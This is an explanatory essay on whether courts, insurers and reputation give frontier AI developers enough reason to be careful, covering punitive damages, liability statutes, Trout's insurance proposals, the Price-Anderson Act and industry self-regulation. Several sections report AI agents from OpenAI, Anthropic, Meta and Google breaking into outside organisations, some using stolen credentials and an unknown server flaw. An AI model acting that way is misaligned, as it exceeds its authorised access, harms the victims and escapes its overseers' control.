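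American courts would probably not allow awards of this size today. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ratio in the example is a thousand to one. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil wants legislatures and courts to loosen the limits on punitive damages, and to add strict liability and compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A statute alone could not override the constitutional limits, though its drafters might persuade a court that the award was a price for risk and not a punishment.

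Lawsuits also take years, so a company that expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 has little reason to worry about a judgment in 2033. After the worst catastrophes, no court would be left to issue a judgment.

### Statutes and bills

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made these claims easier. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, would have presumed that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and would withdraw the proposal, and it formally did so that October.

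The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, for injury, damaged property or lost data, so it would not cover most of the business losses from a cyberattack.

American liability law is mostly state law, so Congress could weaken it by overriding the states. It considered blocking state AI laws twice in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In November, 36 state attorneys general opposed a similar provision in a defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress passed the bill without it. In an executive order that December,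 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Senators have also introduced bills that would change liability directly. Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers who publish technical details from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems. A bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would make it easier to sue AI companies under federal product liability law.

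California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, lets the state approve private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to assess AI systems. Earlier versions would also have given developers some protection from liability. Under the 2025 version, a developer certified by an approved auditor would have had an affirmative defence against some claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Under a later draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

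Neither provision survived. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that meets an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and failing to meet a standard does not create liability by itself. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to write the rules for approving auditors. The dropped provisions would have seriously weakened the law, because a certified developer could have escaped paying for the risks its auditor missed. The final law leaves the judgment to the court, though a jury may well give a clean audit a lot of weight.

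### The lawsuits over the 2026 intrusions

California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the direct victim of the July breach, has indicated that it will not sue and has agreed to a takeover by the chipmaker Nvidia. This is a difficulty for schemes like Weil's, which rely on the victims of small accidents to bring claims. The prospect of a very large award might persuade a victim to sue, but a victim that does business with the defendant may still prefer a quiet settlement.

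A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued instead, on 29 September. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and it relies on AB 316 to block the defence that the agents acted alone. To sue under the state's unfair competition law, LASST had to show an injury of its own, so it says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is not asking for damages. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

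California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is the externality argument in legal form. It seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, for a company seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A court could also count other violations, such as misleading statements to customers, which would make the total much higher. No ruling had been reported by early December.

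Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Anthropic and Google disclosed similar incidents of unauthorised access after OpenAI did. California's attorney general said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies over possible harm to consumers. So far, though, the lawsuits over intrusions have been against OpenAI.

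Florida has gone further than California. Its June lawsuit also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to the Florida Attorney General. That would put his own wealth at risk, which the company's limited liability would otherwise protect. In late September the state added the intrusions to its case and asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*.

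Such an order has an advantage over damages because it applies before the harm happens and doesn't depend on what the company can pay. But it differs greatly from the original case for liability, in which firms would face the right price and choose their own safeguards. Florida is asking a judge to set the conditions under which a company may build frontier AI, and the judge would have no technical staff.

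## Why insurers struggle to cover catastrophic AI losses

Unlike a court, an insurer can hire engineers to assess the danger, and it loses its own money if they misjudge it. It can also charge a company for the risk of a disaster in advance, while the company still has money to pay.

Suppose a chemical plant worth $200 million has a 1-in-500 chance each year of an explosion that would cost its neighbours $1 billion. Better maintenance would cost $600,000 a year and halve the chance. The owner can lose only the plant, so the maintenance would save him an expected $200,000 a year, and he doesn't do it. His manager plans to move on after five years and has a 99 percent chance of leaving before any explosion happens.

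If the owner has to insure the whole $1 billion, the premium is $2 million a year, or $1 million with the maintenance, leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit. He saves $1 million in premiums by spending $600,000 on maintenance, and the saving appears in this year's accounts, where the manager will see it.

The owner would not buy this policy unless the law required it, because it costs $2 million a year and protects him from an expected loss of only $400,000. Trout's reason for making insurance compulsory is that a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never have to pay.

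The insurer also has to know whether the owner maintains the plant. If it charges $2 million either way, the owner saves nothing on insurance by maintaining it. He also no longer risks losing the plant to the neighbours' claims after an explosion, because the insurer pays them. Economists call this weaker incentive to take care moral hazard. Insurance makes the plant safer only if the insurer's inspections and prices increase the owner's care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

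### What an insurer needs

Car insurers set prices using records of millions of past crashes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the systems change so quickly that losses in 2025 would be a poor guide to the risks of a model released in 2027. Insurers can sometimes manage without a record by modelling how an accident would unfold, as they do for nuclear reactors. Trout finds that they cope fairly well with dangers they have recognised but cannot measure, and badly with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 reasonably well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI is somewhere in between, since experts have named several possible disasters but have not agreed on how to model any of them.

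Insurers also need losses not to happen all at once. If a million drivers each have a 5 percent chance a year of a $10,000 claim, the insurer expects to pay $500 million and will almost always pay within 1 percent of that. If a million businesses all use the same AI model, and it has a 5 percent chance a year of failing for all of them and costing each $10,000, the average is still $500 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one.

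Insurers have survived smaller shocks of this kind. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to Trout, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. He adds that cyber insurance is profitable partly because exclusions and limits keep out the worst cases.

Insurers set policy limits to cope with losses that have no natural maximum. A policy with a $50 million limit costs the insurer about $50 million at worst, and any further loss falls on the insured company, or on the victims if the company cannot pay. Because the premium reflects only the insured part of the risk, a policy with a low limit gives the company little extra reason to be careful.

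Insurers need more capital to offer higher limits. Trout estimates that even companies with several very large policies have no more than $20 billion of cover. The spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers was about $1.1 trillion in 2023, and it also had to support the policies on the country's homes, cars and businesses. A cyberattack that caused $5 trillion in losses would exceed that capital more than four times over.

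These limits matter for the $1 trillion company, which would save only $5 billion in expected losses by spending $10 billion to halve its 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If the law made it buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the fair premium would be $200 million, or $100 million after the safety work. The work would then save the company $5.1 billion in total, about half of what it costs.

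In October 2026 Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and said that some cover might be unobtainable at a reasonable price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

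The passage is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. It is better evidence about insurance, because people who sell it agree. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

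Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than an AI catastrophe would cause (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without a limit.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most businesses that use AI have ordinary insurance policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The broker Aon says more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. Insurers are now deciding whether to keep covering this risk.

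In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, and it is considering others for AI agents. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it, and few insurers have used theirs yet. The broker Marsh told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to take their business elsewhere.

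Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. From January 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for AI agents that exceed their authority, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Bloomberg Law notes that some of these policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer cannot explain. Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", so the second exclusion could remove much of the coverage the customer expected.

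These policies can still make AI safer on a small scale. Insurers often price them by running simulations to measure how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit. Cyber insurance went through the same stages, as insurers first left the risk unmentioned, then excluded it, then sold separate policies for it, and it is now profitable. But most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes, so cyber insurance gives little reason to expect a private market for the largest AI losses.

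David Sacks has suggested that insurance could give the White House accord some force. If staff reported a safety problem internally and executives ignored it, an insurer might refuse to cover the executives' legal liability. This risk would frighten executives more than a fine on the company, but it would also give them a reason to discourage staff from writing such reports.

### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

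Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm despite moral hazard only when firms would otherwise be too careless and insurers make the effort to correct this. Firms may be careless because they have limited assets, are racing for customers, have overconfident founders or managers who will soon leave, or hope for a government bailout. Insurers try hardest when they have a few large clients and large policies, and specialist insurers do better than general ones. Mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure, have the best record.

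Studies of pollution fit this account. Insurance against small, frequent spills has sometimes made firms more careless, while insurance against large releases, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced them.

Clear and strict liability also helps. If a claimant has to prove carelessness, an insurer can save money by helping its client hide the evidence. The insurer may also prefer low standards across the industry, because courts often judge a firm by what its competitors do.

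Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot in frontier AI, but not if governments leave it to the market or design an insurance requirement badly. If the law made many AI companies carry about $100 million of coverage each and let insurers choose what to exclude, insurers would exclude catastrophes. Google and Microsoft would probably use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would check the companies' work.

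His preferred rule would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer other than its own captive. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million, so the state would encourage the developers to set up a mutual and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers refused.

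Trout was surprised to find that limited assets were a minor problem for the largest developers. His test was whether they could pay $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover, and in 2025 he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI might not be able to. That doubt is out of date for Anthropic, which held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But a company that can easily pay $20 billion is still judgment-proof against a $5 trillion loss. His finding shows how little private insurance can do about the largest harms, and is not a reason to worry less about the harms themselves.

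The insurer's remaining role is as an inspector. It could refuse cover until a company adopted a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with login security. The premium itself is too small to change what a company builds. Even at 10 percent, the premium on $2 billion of cover would be $200 million a year, which is less than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its October rate.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would know which safeguards to demand, because cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. Trout replies that a mutual could borrow engineers from the developers, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from growing too fast. Premiums of $200 million a year would discourage growth only slightly.

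### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. American utilities largely refused to build reactors in the 1950s without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners bought the $60 million of private insurance then available, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The Act capped total liability at $560 million.

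Congress later replaced the government's share with the industry's own money. The owner of a large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5 percent surcharge if that is not enough. They pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect. With about 95 reactors, the private insurance and these contributions total roughly $16 billion.

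Above that cap, the industry owes nothing. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, which could mean charging the industry more, using taxes or paying only part of the claims. No American accident has come close to the cap. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost insurers about $71 million. But Japan's government expects compensation and decontamination after the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost roughly $100 billion, about six times the American limit.

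In return for the cap, operators give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the private cover, also employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, and adjusts each plant's premium according to what they find. A federal regulator licenses every reactor too, so the insurers are not solely responsible for the industry's safety record.

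Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners pay no premium for the harm above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Much of the disagreement is about the chance of a very large accident, which nobody can observe directly.

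The size of the subsidy also depends on what the owner would have lost without the cap. A utility's subsidiary that owns one reactor and is worth $3 billion could not pay $16 billion anyway, so the cap hardly changes its incentives. But a $1 trillion AI company with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would wipe it out has an expected loss of $10 billion, and a $16 billion cap would cut that to $160 million. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little damage, because firms stop adding safeguards once their potential loss passes a certain level. For companies this rich, the cap would have to be many times the nuclear one.

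The nuclear industry's shared fund may be the better part to copy. Five AI companies worth $1 trillion each could promise $100 billion each, for a total of $500 billion, about thirty times what the nuclear industry has available. Each would then have a reason to worry about the others' safety. But if the fund replaced a company's own liability, the company that caused the disaster would pay only a fifth of the bill. Rivals would also want to inspect one another's work, and AI companies have much stronger commercial reasons to resist that than utilities do. A catastrophe would probably also cause all five share prices to fall sharply just as the companies needed to raise the money.

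### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments usually pay part of the losses from uninsured disasters, so AI developers already have some free public cover. Trout proposes that the state make this cover explicit and charge each company a premium based on its risk.

The state would charge the $1 trillion company $40 billion, the same expected sum that Weil's punitive damages aim to collect, and the safety work would halve the charge. Weil's scheme depends on a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit, but the state could impose the charge without either.

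Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, and Trout accepts that the premium would really be a tax on risk. If each life is valued at $10 million, the premium for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be $80 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's annualised revenue. Anything much riskier would be unaffordable, so the premium would effectively ban it.

Someone would still have to estimate the risk, and officials would face the same disagreement among experts as a jury would. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help after considerable work, but no market could settle bets on extinction.

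Governments have a poor record of charging for risk. The American fund for oil spills relies mainly on a flat tax per barrel, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. The federal backstop for terrorism insurance charges insurers nothing in advance. Some industry officials now want a federal backstop for AI liability, and a government that wants its companies to beat China's would be tempted to provide it cheaply. Developers would then get a promise of public money for less than it was worth, as critics of the Price-Anderson Act say reactor owners have since 1957.

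## Whether reputation makes firms careful

Customers can punish a careless firm without a judge or an insurer by no longer buying from it. They can do this within days, even if the firm has broken no law. A defender of the AI companies can therefore argue that the fear of losing customers already gives firms much of the incentive to be careful that courts and insurers provide poorly.

The standard theory comes from Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises and its managers cared only about money, and argued that repeat business would. A firm that sells shoddy goods at the price of good ones makes an extra profit once, then loses the customers who would have come back. It keeps its promise if those customers are worth more than the one-time gain.

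Reputation makes a firm careful only if the sales it would lose are profitable. When competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, a firm loses nothing by losing its customers, so it cheats on quality. Good quality survives where buyers pay more than the goods cost to make. The extra profit acts like a deposit, which the firm forfeits if buyers catch it cheating.

Klein and Leffler assume that every buyer hears about a lapse. They add in a footnote that cheating pays better when news travels badly. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the future profit at stake, F, by the chance that the lapse comes to light, e. The firm keeps its promise if the one-time gain from breaking it, G, is smaller than the result:

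G < eF

Suppose an AI company could save $500 million by cutting short the tests on a new model, but would lose $50 billion of future profit if customers found out. If customers find out half the time, the expected loss is $25 billion, and the company finishes the tests. If they find out once in a thousand times, the expected loss is only $50 million, and the company cuts the tests short. The two choices are equally profitable when the chance of discovery is 1 in 100.

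Customers quickly notice and complain about many faults in AI products, such as a chatbot inventing legal citations or an agent deleting their files. But if a company skips testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the product looks the same to nearly every customer. They would learn of the lapse only if an employee talked or somebody used the model to make such a weapon. Reputation therefore does more to make firms careful about everyday faults than about tail risks.

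F depends on how much a company values the distant future. A profit of $2.5 billion a year forever is worth $50 billion today at a discount rate of 5 percent, but only $12.5 billion at 20 percent, which raises the break-even chance to 1 in 25. Managers who think the next three years will decide the market act as if their discount rate were high.

Klein and Leffler's reasoning also implies that some companies should be more careful than others. A firm that sells many products, such as Google or Meta, has more to lose if one bad product drives customers away from the rest. A firm that has spent heavily on its name also has more to lose, because it can't recover that money by selling the name after a scandal. Anthropic has presented itself as the safety-minded company for years, so an exposed lapse should hurt it more than it would hurt a rival that made no such claim.

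Reputation can't raise the limit on what a firm can lose, though. A company is worth $1 trillion mainly because investors expect future profits, so losing every customer is another way of losing the same $1 trillion. In the earlier example, $10 billion of safety work would still save the company only $5 billion, even if every customer left after the disaster. But a damaged reputation can cost a firm money when a court would not, such as when nobody can prove the harm or when the lapse was a near miss.

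### Whether customers left OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested the theory. OpenAI's agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown server flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July, about a week later, that its AI was responsible. The story was soon widely known, so if customers care about this kind of lapse, some should have left.

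There is little sign that they did in the first few months. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in July to September, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which relied on one unnamed person and attributed the growth to newer models and business products. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, slightly more than in the previous quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

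The autumn looks worse for OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue (usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. OpenAI's quarterly performance was also nearly 20 percent below its projections. Anthropic kept growing, according to figures in *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, and in other press reports.

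| Revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Annualised, midsummer | about $40 billion (August) | $65 billion (end of July) |
| Annualised, autumn | about $50 billion (end of September) | $81 billion (end of October) |
| Annualised, latest | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $89 billion (analysts' estimate for December) |

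The first OpenAI figure is worked back from the reported growth rate. None of OpenAI's numbers come from audited accounts, and the press has already corrected one of them. In September, reports put its annualised revenue near $70 billion, but documents shared with its backers then showed close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the error to investors adding 70 percent growth to an August figure of $40 billion. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC instead that the higher number included gross revenue from partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. The two columns are therefore better for comparing growth than size.

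In the quarter of the break-in, the two companies grew at almost the same rate, 47 percent for Anthropic and nearly 50 percent for OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, which could mean that business customers waited to leave until their contracts ended. But OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of safety concerns, and in October it launched GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Either decision could have held down revenue, so we can't tell from the revenue figures whether customers penalized OpenAI for carelessness or it lost sales by being cautious with Astra.

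A customer who wanted to leave on principle would also have struggled to find a supplier with a clean record. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model on 5 August. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. KTVU's list includes all of the five American frontier developers except xAI.

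These cases also suggest how easily a lapse can stay hidden. Google disclosed the attacks four months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic found its three incidents when it reviewed 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement. All of these incidents had real victims with computer logs, yet the public didn't learn of most of them for weeks or months. If a company quietly dropped a test, there would be no victim to notice.

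OpenAI did tighten its security rules after July, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. Its sales were growing at the time, so it was probably not reacting to lost customers. Pressure from prosecutors, staff and the press is a more plausible reason, and so is real alarm among its managers.

### Amodei's claim about business customers

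Dario Amodei's account is more hopeful. He told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

Reputation probably does make firms careful about a large part of safety. A bank that lets an agent move money needs one that does what it is told and stops when asked, and it will notice quickly if the agent doesn't. Klein and Leffler's mechanism works well here because the buyer suffers from the fault and buys again every month. Some of the research behind a controllable product may also help control more dangerous systems.

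The claim that reputation makes firms careful applies to much less of what could cause a catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model that no customer had bought, so a buyer comparing products could not have learned about it. A bank that buys a model also gains nothing if its supplier spends an extra $500 million on stopping strangers from using the same model to design a pathogen. The bank may lose a little if the safeguards make the model slower or more expensive.

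Anthropic's growth fits Amodei's claim, but the Wall Street Journal attributes its lead partly to the popularity of Claude's coding tool. Programmers might choose that tool because it is reliable, because it is clever, or because their colleagues use it, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

### The jump in Anthropic's shares

Investors might reward care even if customers don't. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose 15.9 percent that day to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI. The company's value grew by about $190 billion. Taken alone, the rise suggests that investors value caution.

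But a great deal else happened to the shares that day:

- Reuters reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption, after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had cracked a code that protects much of the internet. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, treated this as the main cause.
- MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global ones at the close of trading. Funds that copy an index have to buy whatever joins it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains.
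- Traders were speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations.
- Technology shares rose generally. The Nasdaq index gained 1.45 percent and Google's parent, Alphabet, 7.4 percent, as 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reported for a Korean news site.

The shares were also already recovering. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, below the $83 offer price, then rose about 11 percent on Friday and another 3 percent before the market opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Later on Monday, with the delay already in the news, they were up 7.8 percent, about half of the final gain, according to finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026).

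Economists who study share-price reactions usually subtract the movement of the whole market and treat the rest as the effect of the company's own news. That would leave about 14 percentage points here, but this method can't separate the effects of several pieces of news that arrived together. Anthropic had also been listed for less than two weeks, too short to establish how its shares normally move.

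The encryption announcement turned out to concern possible weaknesses in new standards meant to resist quantum computers, which can't yet break any code that matters. Yet Tangermann (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* that the shares were still holding up on Tuesday morning. If the rumour had produced most of the jump, the price should have dropped back when the rumour proved false. This is some evidence against Tangermann's explanation, but not against the others. According to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another article on the German site, outsiders can't tell which factor was decisive.

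From the price, we can infer only that investors expected to lose less from a six-week delay than they expected to gain from what they took to be good news. That is little evidence of how they would react to a year's delay. They were also reacting to a precaution the company had announced, whereas reputation has to deter firms from skipping precautions in private.

### When customers prefer a careless firm

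Customers can also leave a firm because it is careful. New York State requires car owners to have their vehicles' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the tests. The owner wants a pass, while the people who breathe the exhaust want an honest result. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million of these tests, done from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages and other testing stations.

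Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing them was expensive, since servicing and repairing a single car can bring in more than $2,000 a year. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival led garages to pass roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed.

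Garages that are close together might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues checked several alternative explanations. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition had the largest effect on the cars whose results were easiest to fake, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

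In Klein and Leffler's theory, sellers stay honest because they fear losing repeat business. The same fear led garages in New York to commit fraud, because the fraud benefited their customers and harmed strangers.

AI customers have some of the same preferences. If a model keeps refusing a security company's requests because they look like preparations for an attack, the company may switch to a rival whose model answers them. The company's annoyance is reasonable, since most of its requests are legitimate, but the rival wins the business by checking less. Customers also want new models sooner, and testing delays their release.

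The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect. New York fixed the price of a test, so garages could compete only on service, and above all on how readily they passed cars. A strict AI company can keep customers in other ways, with lower prices or better models. But passing a dirty car was a crime, and the state inspected every garage at least once in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards usually breaks no law and risks no licence.

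### Reputation shared by a whole industry

Firms also share a reputation. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell which firm produced a bad product, the whole industry loses sales. After an AI disaster, the public might turn against all the companies even if everyone knew which one had caused it.

In a simple example, five AI companies each expect $50 billion of future profit, and a disaster at any one of them would cost each of the five $20 billion. One company can save $500 million by skipping a precaution, which adds a 1 in 100 chance of that disaster. Its own expected loss is $200 million, so it skips the precaution. The industry's expected loss is $1 billion, so the other four would gain by making it take the precaution. To do that, they would have to be able to see what it is doing and make it stop.

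After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear utilities realised that one company's accident could close everyone's plants. By the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the subject of the political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Every operator belongs to it. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years, and the chief executives see one another's grades in private.

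Embarrassment in front of rivals did not always make a company fix its plant. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left in 1988. The industry's self-policing worked in that case because a regulator could close the plant.

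Reactors ran much more reliably over the next two decades. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became stricter after 1979, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. INPO and federal inspectors both missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

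The chemical industry faced a similar crisis after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Four years later its American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt. But in its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and members that fell short were unlikely to be expelled.

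Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and there were signs that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, such a programme attracts firms that want a good reputation without doing the work.

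In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution, but they found that it did reduce accidents at members' plants. The difference fits the reputation model, because neighbours and reporters notice an explosion and know whose plant it was, while a gradual release of chemicals is much harder to see. A catastrophic AI accident would be at least as visible as an explosion, but the skipped tests that made it more likely would be as hard to see as a gradual release.

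AI companies meet some of the conditions that helped INPO. Only a few are at the frontier, so they can watch one another more easily, though Chinese developers would be outside any American scheme. They also have some reason to fear a shared backlash, though the events of 2026 have not cost them much so far. Four of the five companies disclosed break-ins by their models between July and September, and investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

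AI companies differ from the utilities most in how they compete. In 1979 a utility typically had a monopoly in its own territory, so it lost nothing by showing a neighbour how it ran a reactor. An AI company that let a rival's engineers examine its models and test results would be showing them what it sells.

Outside inspectors could partly solve this problem. In 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff, and Amodei wants evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. But Anthropic chose METR and could decline to invite it again, whereas a utility that threw out INPO's inspectors would have had to explain itself to the regulator that licensed its reactors. No federal agency licenses frontier AI models or can order a company to stop training one. Until that changes, any scheme the AI companies set up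 among themselves will have weaker sanctions than INPO had at Peach Bottom and be closer to Responsible Care in its early years.

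## How a race lowers the care each firm chooses

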